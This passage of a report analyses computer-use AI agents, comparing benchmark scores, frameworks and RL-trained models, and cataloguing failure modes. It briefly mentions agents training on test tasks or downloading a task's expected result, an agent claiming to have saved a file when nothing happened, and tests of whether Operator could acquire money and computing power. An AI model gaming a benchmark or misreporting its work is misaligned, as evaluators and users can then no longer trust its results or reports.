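| Sai | 28.3 | 73.0 | Framework | Simular |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not listed | 69.2 | August release, offline tasks, best of three runs | Google |
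| GPT-6 Astra | Not listed | 72.6 | August release, offline tasks | OpenAI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0 | 66.9 | August release | Meta |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3 | 69.6 | Maximum effort | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7 | 77.9 | August release, modified tasks and grading | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4 | 68.3 | Maximum effort | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3 | 77.7 | Maximum effort | Snorkel AI |

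The highest full-completion score is 44.3%, for Claude Opus 5, and the highest partial score is 77.9%, for Claude Fable 5.1, but neither figure is secure. Snorkel AI lists two results for Opus 5 under the same settings, 13 points apart on full completion, and doesn't explain the difference. The higher result doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 108, but it does match 43 out of 97, and the lower one matches 33 out of 105, so the two results may cover different sets of tasks. Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for its Fable 5.1 run, so that result is not directly comparable with the others.

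OpenAI reports a partial-credit score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on a subset of the August tasks, 2.4 points above the 70.2% it reports for Claude Opus 5. This is not the share of tasks Astra completed, which cannot be reliably calculated from the score. Sai, an agent from the company Simular, had almost the same partial-credit score and completed 28.3% of tasks, while Fable 5.1 scored five points higher on partial credit and completed 41.7%.

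In *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, Cross (2026) mistakenly presented Sai's partial score as a success rate and concluded that the agent could handle roughly three-quarters of the tasks without human help. Simular's own count shows that Sai fully completed little more than a quarter of them.

Partial-credit scores from developers and outside testers mostly agree where both are available. OpenAI reported 62.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Snorkel AI measured 62.7%. Anthropic reported 55.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, within one percentage point of Yuan and colleagues' result. Agreement is less likely when testers change the setup. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gives its agent command-line tools and uses Qwen3.7-Plus as the agent, the simulated user and the judge, whereas Yuan and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the simulated user and judge. Model-based judging decides 11.5% of the total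 score, so a lenient judge could raise the partial score by as much as 11.5 percentage points.

Neither Snorkel AI nor Steel lists an OSWorld 2.0 score for the newer models GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI released Astra on 17 November and compared it with Fable 5.2 on a different test of professional work, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

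### Web benchmarks

Developers also test agents on browser-only tasks. WebArena uses self-hosted copies of shops, forums and similar sites. OpenAI reported that CUA scored 58.1% on it, compared with 78.2% for people and 57.1% for the best earlier web agent. WebVoyager uses live sites such as Amazon and Google Maps. CUA scored 87.0% on it, the same as the best earlier web agent, and OpenAI described most of the tasks as relatively simple.

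Testers often use a model to judge success on live sites, including those in WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, and a lenient judge can raise the score. This could partly explain why OpenAI reported 87.0% for its agent on WebVoyager while Browserbase measured only 61.0%. If the agent really succeeded 61% of the time, and the judge made errors at the rates Sun and colleagues measured for GPT-4o on other runs, it would approve 96.8% of the successes and 31% of the failures, for an apparent score of 71%. Leniency of that size would account for 10 of the 26 points. Differences in prompts, or sites that blocked one tester and not the other, could account for more.

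### Why higher scores do not measure the effect of RL

Single-model OSWorld scores rose by 48 points from CUA in January 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in August 2026. In that time, developers also changed their base models, training data and prompts, and XLANG Lab changed the tasks. A single change other than RL can raise scores more than RL does. For example, raising the step budget from 15 to 100 added 20 points to Claude Sonnet 4.5's score without any training, slightly more than the largest RL gain in the before-and-after experiments.

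XLANG Lab instead attributed the best scores of mid-2025 mainly to large collections of recorded human work. It did not test this by removing the recordings, but ByteDance's efforts to collect such data for UI-TARS make it plausible. The lab also noted that o3 reached 23.0%, against about 5% for GPT-4o, and took this as a sign that better general training helps with computer use. OpenAI had used RL to train o3 to reason, so RL may well have contributed to that gain without any practice at operating a computer.

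Agents may also score higher because they were trained on the test's own tasks. XLANG Lab publishes the tasks and their checking scripts, and the ComputerSD team openly trained on 222 of them. Epoch AI rates the risk of such contamination as medium. It also notes that an agent with internet access could download a task's expected result, though it knows of no agent that has done so.

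## Trained agents compared with prompted agents in frameworks

Several of the highest OSWorld scores come from models inside frameworks, although developers of native agent models hope that training will make frameworks unnecessary. ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* argues that frameworks are brittle and hard to scale because they depend on rules written by experts, and that a single trained model avoids these problems. If so, training should replace frameworks for planning, memory, error recovery and choosing tools.

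Early results favoured the trained models. In January 2025, CUA scored 38.1% on OSWorld and UI-TARS scored 24.6%, each using a single model that worked from screenshots. The best earlier agent of any kind had scored 22.0%. Frameworks caught up within months. Agent S2, from the company Simular, uses a manager that sets subgoals and a worker that carries them out. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro it reached 41.4%, above CUA but below UI-TARS-1.5.

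Its successor, Agent S3, appeared about a month after UI-TARS-2. The table compares the percentage of tasks each completed. The figures for Agent S3 come from *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025).

| Benchmark | Agent S3 with GPT-5 | UI-TARS-2 |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 62.6 | 47.5 |
| WindowsAgentArena | 50.2 | 50.6 |
| AndroidWorld | 68.1 | 73.3 |

Neither approach scored higher on every platform. Agent S3 could write and run code on Ubuntu and Windows but not on Android, where it fell behind. But code can't fully explain the results, since the two agents tied on Windows even though Agent S3 could run code there. They also used different base models, so these scores don't show how much training or the framework contributed. Tests that change one part of a system at a time are more informative.

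### Planning

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran GPT-5 inside Agent S2 with and without the manager. They then made Agent S3 by adding a coding agent, which writes and runs short programs when the main model calls it.

| Setup with GPT-5 | OSWorld score (%) | Model calls per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S2 | 48.8 | 74 | 39 |
| Agent S2 without the manager | 57.9 | 41 | 19 |
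| Agent S3 | 62.6 | 35 | 15 |

Removing the planner raised the score by 9.1 points and halved the time. The team attributes this to current models' ability to keep a short plan in context, while a separate planner's subgoals may become outdated. In the slide example, the manager might set the subgoal "double-click the title" just before a dialog box covers the slide. A worker that plans for itself can close the box first.

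This result is good evidence that a strong model no longer needs a separate planner for tasks of OSWorld's length. It is weaker evidence that RL on computer tasks helps, because GPT-5 is a general model and OpenAI has not disclosed whether its training included desktop tasks. The experiment also tested only one planner, and a better one might have helped.

Other parts of a framework still added a great deal. OpenAI's o3 scored 23.0% alone on the verified leaderboard and 61.1% inside Agent S3. The framework added code execution and a separate grounding model. The grounding model may account for much of the gain if o3 is better at planning than at clicking accurately.

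Even an agent trained with RL on computer tasks did better as part of a framework. CoAct-1, which combines OpenAI's CUA with o3, o4-mini and a coding agent, scored 59.9%, against 38.1% for CUA alone. CoAct-1 added the other models and the ability to write code at the same time, so it is unknown how much each contributed to the gain.

### Choosing among several runs

The largest later gain in the Agent S work came from running the whole task several times and keeping one result. An agent that fails a task once may well succeed on another try, but the system then has to recognise which attempt was good.

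Simular's method, Behavior Judge, starts all the attempts from identical copies of the machine. For each action, a model compares the screens before and after and writes down what changed. If the agent clicked "Save" and nothing happened, the description should record that, even if the agent reported saving the file. A judging model then compares all the attempts at once, using these descriptions and the first and last screenshots, and picks one.

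With ten attempts per task, GPT-5's score rose from 62.6% to 69.9%, and the smaller GPT-5 Mini's rose from 49.8% to 60.2%. Five attempts by GPT-5 and five by Claude Opus 4.5 gave a score of 72.6%, just above the human score of 72.4%. These gains depended on comparing attempts directly. When the team had a different judge rate each GPT-5 Mini attempt separately and kept the highest-rated one, the score was only 50.4%.

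In a test with four GPT-5 attempts per task, at least one attempt succeeded on 74.7% of tasks, but the judge picked a successful one on only 66.5%. According to the team's own inspection, some of the judge's apparent mistakes were valid solutions that OSWorld's scripts rejected. Others came from errors in the descriptions, such as a minus sign that the describing model overlooked.

GRPO also compares several attempts, but uses the comparison to update the model's weights. Because Behavior Judge doesn't train the model, it has to generate and compare attempts again for every new task. One attempt with GPT-5 cost about $0.72, so ten cost about $7.20, not including the judging.

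The method also needs tasks that an agent can safely repeat. Ten attempts at renaming a slide can run on ten virtual machines, but ten attempts at sending an email may send ten emails. Simular's team acknowledges that attempts can interfere with each other in this way when they share an account or shopping cart.

### Recipes and code on macOS

In *MacAgentBench*, Fu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested the same models in different setups on 676 tasks in 25 macOS applications. In the simplest setup, the model saw screenshots and controlled only the mouse and keyboard. Agent S3 added code and AppleScript, Apple's language for controlling applications. OpenClaw, an open-source framework that runs on the Mac itself, added memory, web search and a library of ready-made instructions called skills. The skill for Apple's Reminders app, for example, explains how to add, edit and complete reminders with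 a command-line program.

The team also separated tasks for which OpenClaw had a recipe from those without one, leaving out unclear cases. Scores are percentages of tasks solved on a single attempt.

| Model and setup | All tasks | Recipe available | No recipe | Several applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, screen control | 39.2 | 55.9 | 16.2 | 20.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Agent S3 | 66.9 | 84.3 | 48.8 | 40.7 |
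| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenClaw | 73.7 | 89.4 | 45.6 | 63.6 |
| GPT-5.4, screen control | 58.4 | 67.6 | 45.6 | 48.6 |
| GPT-5.4, Agent S3 | 58.9 | 72.6 | 41.9 | 41.4 |
| GPT-5.4, OpenClaw | 60.7 | 77.9 | 33.8 | 45.0 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that OpenClaw's advantage comes mainly from its recipes, which is true of its lead over Agent S3. With Claude, OpenClaw was about five points ahead of Agent S3 on tasks with a recipe and three points behind on tasks without one. But recipes are not the main source of OpenClaw's lead over plain screen control, which was still 29 points on tasks without a recipe.

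The ability to run code probably explains a good part of those 29 points. Over a fifth of the benchmark's tasks are command-line work, and another 60% mix commands with the graphical interface. An agent limited to mouse and keyboard has to open a terminal window and type the commands there. Both frameworks add code execution along with their other features, so the results don't isolate the effect of planning or memory.

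GPT-5.4 gained almost nothing from either framework. It did best by itself on tasks without a recipe and on tasks that involve several applications, where planning and memory should matter most. This is what one would expect if the model had learned to handle planning and memory during training.

Part of the difference between the models may come from the prompt for screen control, which was the same for both. It asked for mouse and keyboard commands written in Python, a format that may have suited GPT-5.4 better. *OpenForge RL* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lists the developers' own OSWorld-Verified scores as 72.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.0% for GPT-5.4, so a 19-point gap on macOS is surprising. Some of Claude's gain from frameworks may only make up for a poor setup.

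Models trained specifically for computer use did badly. UI-TARS-72B solved 13.2% of the tasks and OpenCUA-32B 18.8%, while Qwen3-VL-32B, a general model the same size as OpenCUA-32B, solved 21.3% alone and 37.4% inside Agent S3. The team tested the specialised models only on their own because these models could not reliably produce the output formats that the frameworks require. Training on one format had made them harder to combine with other software.

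A newer trained agent did much better without a framework's tools. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes an agent that works only from screenshots, which Alibaba's Qwen team and XLANG Lab trained with RL on whole tasks. They report that it scored 69.2% on MacAgentBench, higher than Claude Opus 4.6 in Agent S3 but 4.5 points lower than Claude in OpenClaw. The general model Qwen3.7 scored 57.1% in the same test. These are the developers' own figures, and the agent is newer than the models Fu and colleagues tested, so the results don't establish that training beats a framework. But they show that an agent using only screen control can score much higher on macOS than Claude's 39.2% suggested.

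### Memory

A long task produces more screenshots than a model can usefully process, so the agent has to limit what stays in the model's context. In UI-TARS-2, code around the model keeps the thoughts, actions and screens from the most recent steps in full, which ByteDance calls working memory. The code replaces older steps with summaries of what the agent was trying to do and how it turned out, which form the episodic memory. The model uses both memories, the user's instruction and the current screen to choose its next thought and action.

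The model's weights determine how it uses the recent steps and the summaries, but the division between the two is part of the design, much as it would be in a framework. ByteDance does not give the length of the window of recent steps or say what writes the summaries. It also published no comparison of results with and without the summaries, so their contribution is unknown.

Qwen-CUA uses a simpler rule and no summaries. It keeps at most 20 screenshots. When the twenty-first arrives, the software replaces the oldest ten with a fixed line of text, so from then on the context holds between 11 and 20. The model's earlier thoughts and actions stay in the context. An invoice number that appeared on screen at step 3 is still available at step 40 only if the model wrote it down or typed it somewhere.

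The Qwen team applied the same rule during RL. They cut each long attempt into slices that match what the model would see in use, and gave every slice the reward for the whole attempt. In principle, the model can then learn what to write down before a screenshot disappears, though the rule for discarding screenshots remains outside its weights. *Qwen-CUA* does not report how much the larger window or the matching slices improved its scores.

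### Tools and the choice between them

UI-TARS-2 can also call functions that bypass the screen, such as terminal commands and external services. ByteDance tested the model with and without these functions on BrowseComp, a set of hard research questions whose answers require several linked facts. On the English questions, it scored 29.6% with the functions and 7.0% with the screen alone. On the Chinese version, it scored 50.5% and 32.1%.

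The low screen-only scores are more likely due to the slowness of reading pages one screenful at a time than to lack of practice. A single question can require many pages, and although training can make an agent better at scrolling and clicking, it can't make the interface return a whole document at once. Lack of practice is an unlikely reason because ByteDance had used RL to train the model on research questions that it had to answer from screenshots.

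Training with tools can still improve an agent's work without them. On information-seeking tasks, ByteDance trained one model with both the screen and tools, and it beat a model trained only with the screen when both used the screen alone. The first model may have learned research skills that apply with either interface, such as which clue to look up first. The evidence is training curves from one kind of task, and ByteDance gave no benchmark scores for this comparison.

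Adding a tool does not always help. The Qwen team tested its models with and without Bash, a program for running text commands. The test used MyPCBench, a set of tasks involving one simulated user's files, accounts and history.

| Model | Score without Bash | Score with Bash | Turns without Bash | Turns with Bash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7 | 51.6 | 41.8 | 69.3 | 53.4 |
| Qwen-CUA | 58.7 | 55.1 | 63.6 | 49.1 |

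Bash shortened the runs by about 23%, but both models completed less of the work. The team concludes that the models have not fully learned when to switch between the screen and the command line, and suggests training on both together. Qwen-CUA trained without a shell, so little in its training would have taught it when to use one. UI-TARS-2 had trained with its functions and gained from them. The benchmarks are too different for a direct comparison, but the contrast suggests that access to a tool is separate from skill in choosing it, and that RL can supply only the skill.

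### Training inside a framework

Developers can also train a model while it runs inside a framework. This is difficult with ordinary RL software, which is designed to control the model's inputs and outputs itself. A framework may rewrite the context, call a second copy of the model for a subtask, or retry a failed request, all without the training software detecting it.

Yu and colleagues solve this with a proxy, a program that sits between the framework and the model. The framework runs in its own container and sends requests as usual. The proxy passes each request to the model in training, returns the answer, and keeps a copy of both. When the attempt ends, a checker supplies the reward, and the software turns each stored request and its answer into a training example. Every example from a successful attempt normally gets the full reward.

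Frameworks differ in how many requests they make, so a long attempt could dominate its GRPO group because it contains more requests. The team avoids this by comparing each attempt's average reward with those of the others in the group. They also discard attempts that end in a crash or a lost connection, since penalizing the model for those would teach it nothing useful.

The team used this method to train an 8-billion-parameter screenshot agent, which improved on desktop and web benchmarks after RL. To study frameworks more closely, they used text-based agents, which use tools for everyday tasks such as reading email and updating helpdesk tickets. They trained two models on the same tasks with supervised learning and RL, one only in ZeroClaw, a lightweight version of OpenClaw, and the other in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and OpenAI's Codex. The table gives the percentage of ClawEval tasks each model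 solved in each framework.

| Training | ZeroClaw | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| ZeroClaw only | 46.0 | 14.7 | 16.8 |
| All three | 48.5 | 20.9 | 32.5 |

Some of the skill carried over to unfamiliar frameworks, but much of it did not. When the model ran inside Codex, training on ZeroClaw alone added 4.6 points, compared with 20.3 points for training on all three frameworks. The model had evidently learned how to work with a particular framework as well as how to do the tasks.

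RL also changed which tools the model chose. In a sample of 100 attempts before RL and 100 after, general shell commands fell from 22.6% to 13.9% of its tool calls in ZeroClaw, and it used tools designed for the job more often. This is more direct evidence than any result from screen agents that training can build tool choice into a model's weights.

Training of this kind makes it misleading to sort agents into trained models and frameworks, because RL can adapt a model's weights to the surrounding code while that code still manages context and offers tools. Qwen-CUA is a mild example, since it was trained with the rule that discards its old screenshots. For such agents, it is more useful to ask whether the code used in training is also used in deployment.

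### Error recovery and the missing comparison

OpenAI credited error recovery to RL more clearly than any other function, but this claim has the least direct evidence. Yu and colleagues found that after RL their text-based model more often completed tasks in which a command had failed, but recovery remained the weakest ability they measured. Recovery could be even harder for an agent that works from screenshots, because a failed command usually returns an error message, while a click that misses a button may return nothing.

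To find out which of a framework's functions a model learns through RL, researchers would need to test the same model before and after training, first alone and then with the framework's parts added one at a time. If RL teaches planning, a separate planner should help the model less after RL than before. The same test would work for an error-checking module or a store of summaries.

Yu and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this test. Before RL, their fine-tuned model solved 36.2% of ClawEval tasks in a simple loop and 44.5% in ZeroClaw, a difference of 8.3 points. After RL, it solved 45.1% and 48.5%, and the difference shrank to 3.4 points. RL therefore seems to have replaced part of what ZeroClaw supplied. But ZeroClaw differs from the simple loop in several ways, the team gave no margin of error for these scores, and the agents did not use a screen.

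In screen agents, short-range planning is the ability with the strongest evidence of having moved into the model's weights, though GPT-5 may have gained it from general training. Tool choice has moved only partly, and mainly in models trained with the tools. Code execution, recipes, the rules for trimming context and the comparison of several runs remain outside the weights. No one has yet measured how much of an agent's memory and error recovery comes from its weights and how much from the surrounding code.

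## Where trained agents still fail at tasks

An OSWorld score shows how often an agent fails but not why. To learn why, researchers have to read records of individual runs or repeat the same task many times. OpenAI did both in January 2025 with CUA, the model behind Operator. Newer evidence comes from three 2026 benchmarks, OSWorld 2.0, OSWorld-Pro and *OS-Omni*. The first two test agents on desktop work. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 300 tasks in Windows, Linux, macOS, iOS, Android and web browsers.

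The table's verdict on each type of failure is based on similar failures in different tests, because the 2026 benchmarks do not repeat OpenAI's tasks. Most of the newer agents are general models whose developers have not disclosed how much the models practised on interfaces, so any improvement may not be due to RL.

| Failure | Verdict for the strongest agents in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Clicking in the wrong place | Reduced, now rare on Linux desktops |
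| Misreading exact text on the screen | Reduced, mainly by avoiding the screen |
| Struggling with unfamiliar interfaces | Persistent, especially on iOS and macOS |
| Losing track of conditions and hidden information | Persistent |
| Planning many moves ahead | Persistent, on indirect evidence |
| Repeating failed repairs | Reduced |
| Succeeding on one run and failing on the next | Unclear, since the evidence dates from 2025 |
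| Wasting steps, time and money | Persistent on long tasks |

### Ten attempts at each task

OpenAI published the number of successes in ten attempts at each of eight prompts:

| Task for CUA | Successes out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Compare three kinds of bear on Britannica and save the links | 10 |
| Create a shopping list with seven items in Todoist | 10 |
| Make a Spotify playlist of popular 1990s songs | 10 |
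| Find a deal on a particular soda at Target | 9 |
| Find a London concert hall, with hints about the website | 8 |
| Find the same concert hall without the hints | 3 |
| Find a house in Seattle that meets several conditions | 3 |
| Enter and format text in an online HTML editor | 4 |

CUA reliably performed simple actions, even when it had to repeat them many times, as in the shopping list task. It did much worse when searching for an energy-efficient townhouse of about 1,500 square feet, with at least three bedrooms and two bathrooms, priced between $600,000 and $800,000. A website's filters can handle price and bedrooms, but an agent may have to read individual listings to judge energy efficiency.

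In the concert hall search, the hints pointed CUA to the website's filters. If the hints had made no difference, a gap as large as 8 against 3 would still appear by chance about 7% of the time. Assuming the gap is real, CUA could operate the filters, but without the hints it often failed to choose that method.

### Clicks and drags

In 2024, OSWorld reported misplaced clicks in more than three-quarters of the failed runs it examined. CUA's perfect scores on the shopping-list and playlist tasks suggest that agents were clicking much more accurately by early 2025, at least on familiar websites.

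Zhilin Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA measured the problem in more detail for OSWorld-Pro. Annotators used more than 67,000 labels to mark which subgoal each step of the recorded runs aimed at, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. GPT-5.6 Sol then judged new runs by 14 models in the same way. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which the agent completed every possible subgoal and the percentage of each kind of action that made progress.

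| Model | Tasks completed | Clicks | Drags and pointer moves | Keyboard actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7 | 92.5 | 74.3 | 92.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7 | 86.3 | 41.0 | 89.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7 | 89.0 | 73.9 | 92.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8 | 86.9 | 66.5 | 73.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 38.7 | 54.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 32.1 | 82.7 | 51.6 | 79.3 |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9 | 39.0 | 24.2 | 78.2 |

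A click can land where the agent intended and still make no progress, for example by opening the wrong menu, so Opus 5 probably misplaced fewer than 11% of its clicks. The judge is also much less reliable about progress than about completion. Its progress labels had an F1 score of 74.7 against the human ones, compared with 94.1 for a second person, so small differences between models mean little. But the large differences match what the NVIDIA team saw in the runs, where MiniMax M3 often missed buttons, such as the one that closes a window, while Claude and GPT-5.6 rarely did.

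An agent can click accurately and still fail its task. Qwen 3.8 27B made progress with 83% of its clicks but completed only 32% of the tasks. From Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, the share of useful drags rose by 33 percentage points, but the share of completed tasks rose by only one point.

Fine visual work is a particular weakness of some agents but not others. In *OSWorld 2.0*, 45 of the 108 tasks depend on precise shapes or positions, such as rebuilding an object in FreeCAD, a program for designing 3D parts. Claude Opus 4.7 earned 43.9% of the partial credit on these tasks, compared with about 49% overall. GPT-5.5 also averaged about 49% overall but earned 51.2% on these tasks.

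### Reading text off the screen

CUA often misread strings of random characters. In its tests of biological risk, OpenAI asked Operator to find a published virus genome and report the first 60 letters. It reached the right page in all ten attempts and reported the wrong letters every time. On a DNA supplier's website, it correctly reported an English sentence in all ten attempts. This is probably because a language model can guess an unclear letter from the rest of an English sentence, but not from the rest of a DNA sequence. Errors also add up over long strings, so an agent that reads 95% of letters correctly will get 60 in a row right only about 5% of the time.

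Operator completed 1% of the full set of biology tasks. OpenAI suggested that molecular biology may have been far outside its training, so misreading was probably not the only cause.

The same weakness affected tests of whether Operator could acquire money and computing power by itself. When it needed a long password-like key or a Bitcoin address, it almost always read the characters from the screen and retyped them, although it could have copied and pasted them or saved them to a file. It created a Bitcoin wallet in 10% of attempts, or 30% with more detailed instructions. GPT-4o, the model from which OpenAI trained CUA, had succeeded 86% of the time on the original test, before OpenAI adapted it to a screen and mouse. The model apparently lost most of this ability because it had to work through the screen.

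Detailed instructions helped much more on another task, loading a packaged program and starting a server, where they raised Operator's success rate from 0% to 90%. As in the concert hall search, Operator could carry out the steps but did not find them by itself.

Many newer agents can avoid much of this reading because they work directly with code and files. A command can move a key from one file to another without the model transcribing it. Agents that have only the screen still make reading errors. Shen and colleagues, who gave their agents only screenshots, list misread documents and diagrams among the most common mistakes.

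### Unfamiliar interfaces

CUA succeeded only four times in the HTML editor. OpenAI attributed this partly to CUA's lack of practice with such interfaces, which led to a lot of trial and error. CUA was also imprecise at editing text, so the task does not show how much the lack of practice contributed to its failures.

OSWorld-Pro tests agents on unfamiliar interfaces. One group of 79 tasks uses unusual Linux versions and desktop layouts, while another uses less common applications. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 82.1% of the tasks in less common applications but only 60.8% of those on unusual systems. Qwen 3.8 27B completed 43.6% and 12.7%, respectively. Zhilin Wang and colleagues suggest that developers rarely train on such systems because doing so has little commercial value. But GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the unusual systems (78.5%) than in the less common applications (76.1%).

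The differences between whole platforms are larger. The table shows the percentage of OS-Omni tasks that people and the three best models completed:

| | Linux | Web | Android | Windows | macOS | iOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 74.6 | 76.9 | 72.6 | 78.4 | 79.8 | 75.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.4 | 70.8 | 81.3 | 62.5 | 54.2 | 41.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.6 | 87.5 | 77.1 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
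| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.8 | 81.3 | 66.7 | 58.3 | 39.6 | 18.8 |

All three models beat the human testers on Linux but did far worse than them on iOS. Harder tasks probably don't explain the gap, because the team adjusted the tasks to require similar numbers of human steps on each platform, and people succeeded about equally often on all of them. Some of the difficulty comes from the controls. To set a date on a phone, an agent may have to spin a picker wheel, whereas a desktop program would let it type the date.

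Training may be another cause. OSWorld runs on Ubuntu Linux, and several of the research teams that have published their methods trained their agents there. Shen and colleagues note that their macOS and iOS tasks require Apple hardware, which would make it harder to run thousands of practice attempts at once. Whatever the cause, a high score on a Linux benchmark is weak evidence that an agent can use an iPhone or a Mac.

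### Losing track of the task

CUA's seven failures in ten house searches were an early sign of trouble with tasks that have many conditions. OSWorld 2.0 contains much harder cases, and its designers labelled each task with the difficulties it contains. A task can have several labels, and these six matter most here:

| Difficulty | Tasks | Example or description |
|---|---|---|
| Combining sources | 46 | Matching receipts in an email account to bank charges |
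| Visual precision | 45 | Rebuilding a part in FreeCAD |
| Hidden information | 43 | Recovering an employee's details from an old report |
| Tracking many items | 43 | Keeping a large set of records consistent |
| Conflicting information | 39 | Telling an outdated record from a current one |
| Changes during the task | 10 | Revising an expense claim after a new email arrives |

A low score on tasks labelled with a given difficulty doesn't prove that the difficulty caused the failures, because an agent may fail before reaching it. The team therefore read runs by Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3 and sorted them into three groups. In some runs the agent dealt with the difficulty, and in others it failed because of it. The rest did not test the difficulty, for example because the agent had already failed for another reason or had found a shortcut.

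According to *OSWorld 2.0*, all the agents were weak at finding hidden information, tracking many items, resolving conflicts and responding to changes. Combining sources is not on this list, although it is the most common difficulty, so agents may find it easier to collect facts from several places than to work out which are missing or out of date. The agents also dropped conditions stated in the instructions and guessed when they should have asked the user.

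The evidence on changes during a task is thinner because it comes from only ten tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each earned about 45% of the partial credit on those tasks, only a few points below their averages. Both agents often missed a message that arrived while they were working, even though OpenAI had credited RL with teaching the earlier CUA to adapt to unexpected events.

Shen and colleagues found similar failures in November 2026. Agents lost information they had copied from one application before they could use it in another, or forgot one of the files they were supposed to produce. The test may have caused some of this forgetting, because it showed each agent only the current screen and its three most recent steps. To remember a number for longer, an agent would have to keep repeating it in its notes.

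Other runs failed at the very end, when the screen looked right but the agent had not saved the result or had saved it in the wrong form. In a simulated travel service, one agent made five confirmed bookings, the correct number, but booked one item twice and left another out. An agent that checked only the number of bookings would have missed both mistakes.

### Planning ahead

UI-TARS-2 was weakest in games that need long plans. Its scores in *Gem-11* and *Hex-frvr* levelled off while ByteDance was training it, and the finished model also did poorly in two games it had not trained on. According to the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report*, it scored 0.3 in Sokoban and 16.0 in Tetris, while OpenAI's o3 scored 2.0 and 31.0. In Candy Crush it beat o3 by 163.2 to 106.0.

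Sokoban is a good test of planning because the player can push boxes but not pull them. One push into a corner can make a level impossible, and the mistake may not become apparent until many moves later, so the next screenshot is little help to an agent that learns mainly by acting and looking at the result. For the games where training had stalled, ByteDance suggested improving credit assignment, search and memory.

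The 2026 benchmarks consist mainly of office and everyday tasks, where agents usually have more chances to undo a mistake. Success falls steeply on the long tasks, but this could be due to poor memory as much as poor planning. There is therefore no good evidence that newer agents have overcome UI-TARS-2's weakness.

### Failed repairs

When Operator wrote code in an ordinary text editor, it often made a mistake, tried to fix it, and made another. OpenAI reports that these errors sometimes compounded until the agent ran out of time fixing them. OpenAI had allowed up to 400 steps per attempt, so more steps would not necessarily have helped.

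The table gives OSWorld-Pro's figures for the average number of steps newer agents spent on each kind of subgoal and the share of possible subgoals they completed.

| Model | Completed subgoal | Possible but never completed | Impossible | Possible subgoals completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.2 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 85.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.7 | 12.1 | 12.1 | 86.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.7 | 18.9 | 32.2 | 91.0 |
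| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.9 | 28.7 | 39.8 | 89.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.3 | 9.1 | 12.1 | 92.8 |
| MiniMax M3 | 21.2 | 64.3 | 80.7 | 52.5 |

Opus 5 gave up on an impossible subgoal after 9.5 steps on average, while Opus 4.7 kept going for 32.2. Giving up early saves time, but the two Claude models that gave up soonest also completed the smallest share of possible subgoals among the four, perhaps because they sometimes mistake a difficult subgoal for an impossible one. GPT-5.6 Terra gave up almost as quickly as Opus 5 and still completed 92.8% of possible subgoals, so giving up early doesn't have to mean completing fewer of them.

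Averages can hide long stalls. In one run, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions. A checker that looked only at the final state would have counted the run as an ordinary success.

On OSWorld 2.0, agents spent less than 7% of their effort on noticing and repairing errors. Opus 4.7 spent under 2% on recovery and about 3% on repair. These agents left most tasks unfinished, so in many runs they evidently failed to notice that something was wrong, rather than having little to fix.

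### How small errors add up

If an agent performs each step correctly 99% of the time and any error makes the task fail, it will complete a task of $n$ steps with probability $0.99^n$. For 30 steps, about the average run length on the original OSWorld, this is 74%. For 318 steps, the average for Claude Opus 4.7 on OSWorld 2.0, it is 4%. To succeed half the time at that length, the agent would need to perform 99.78% of its steps correctly.

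Real agents succeed more often than this calculation implies because most errors are not fatal. On OSWorld-Pro, 13.5% of the steps that Opus 5 aimed at a possible subgoal made no progress. If each of these had ended the run, Opus 5 would have completed a task of its average length, 76 steps, about once in 60,000 attempts. It actually completed 75.7% of the tasks. Some of the steps that made no progress were probably harmless checks, and the agent recovered from many of the others.

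Even partial recovery makes a large difference. An agent that errs on 1% of its steps and repairs four out of five errors makes a fatal error on only 0.2% of steps. It will complete a 318-step task 53% of the time.

Errors are also concentrated in fewer tasks than they would be if each subgoal were independent. If Opus 5 had an independent 85.6% chance of completing each subgoal, it would finish a task with nine subgoals only a quarter of the time. Errors cluster partly because the subgoals depend on one another. For example, an agent that fails to create a spreadsheet can't add a chart to it.

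Other departures from the formula make long tasks harder than it predicts. Claude Opus 4.8 completed about 83% of the original OSWorld tasks. With 30 steps per task, that corresponds to a fatal error on 0.6% of steps. At the same rate, it would have completed about 32% of tasks with 190 steps, its average on OSWorld 2.0 when it took one action per step, but it completed 18.5%. The newer tasks also contain more hidden information and conflicting records. An agent that misunderstands the assignment at the start can still fail even if it performs every later click correctly.

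### Repeated runs

A user who delegates the same job every week needs an agent that succeeds every time. OpenAI's trials measure this reliability only roughly, because ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%.

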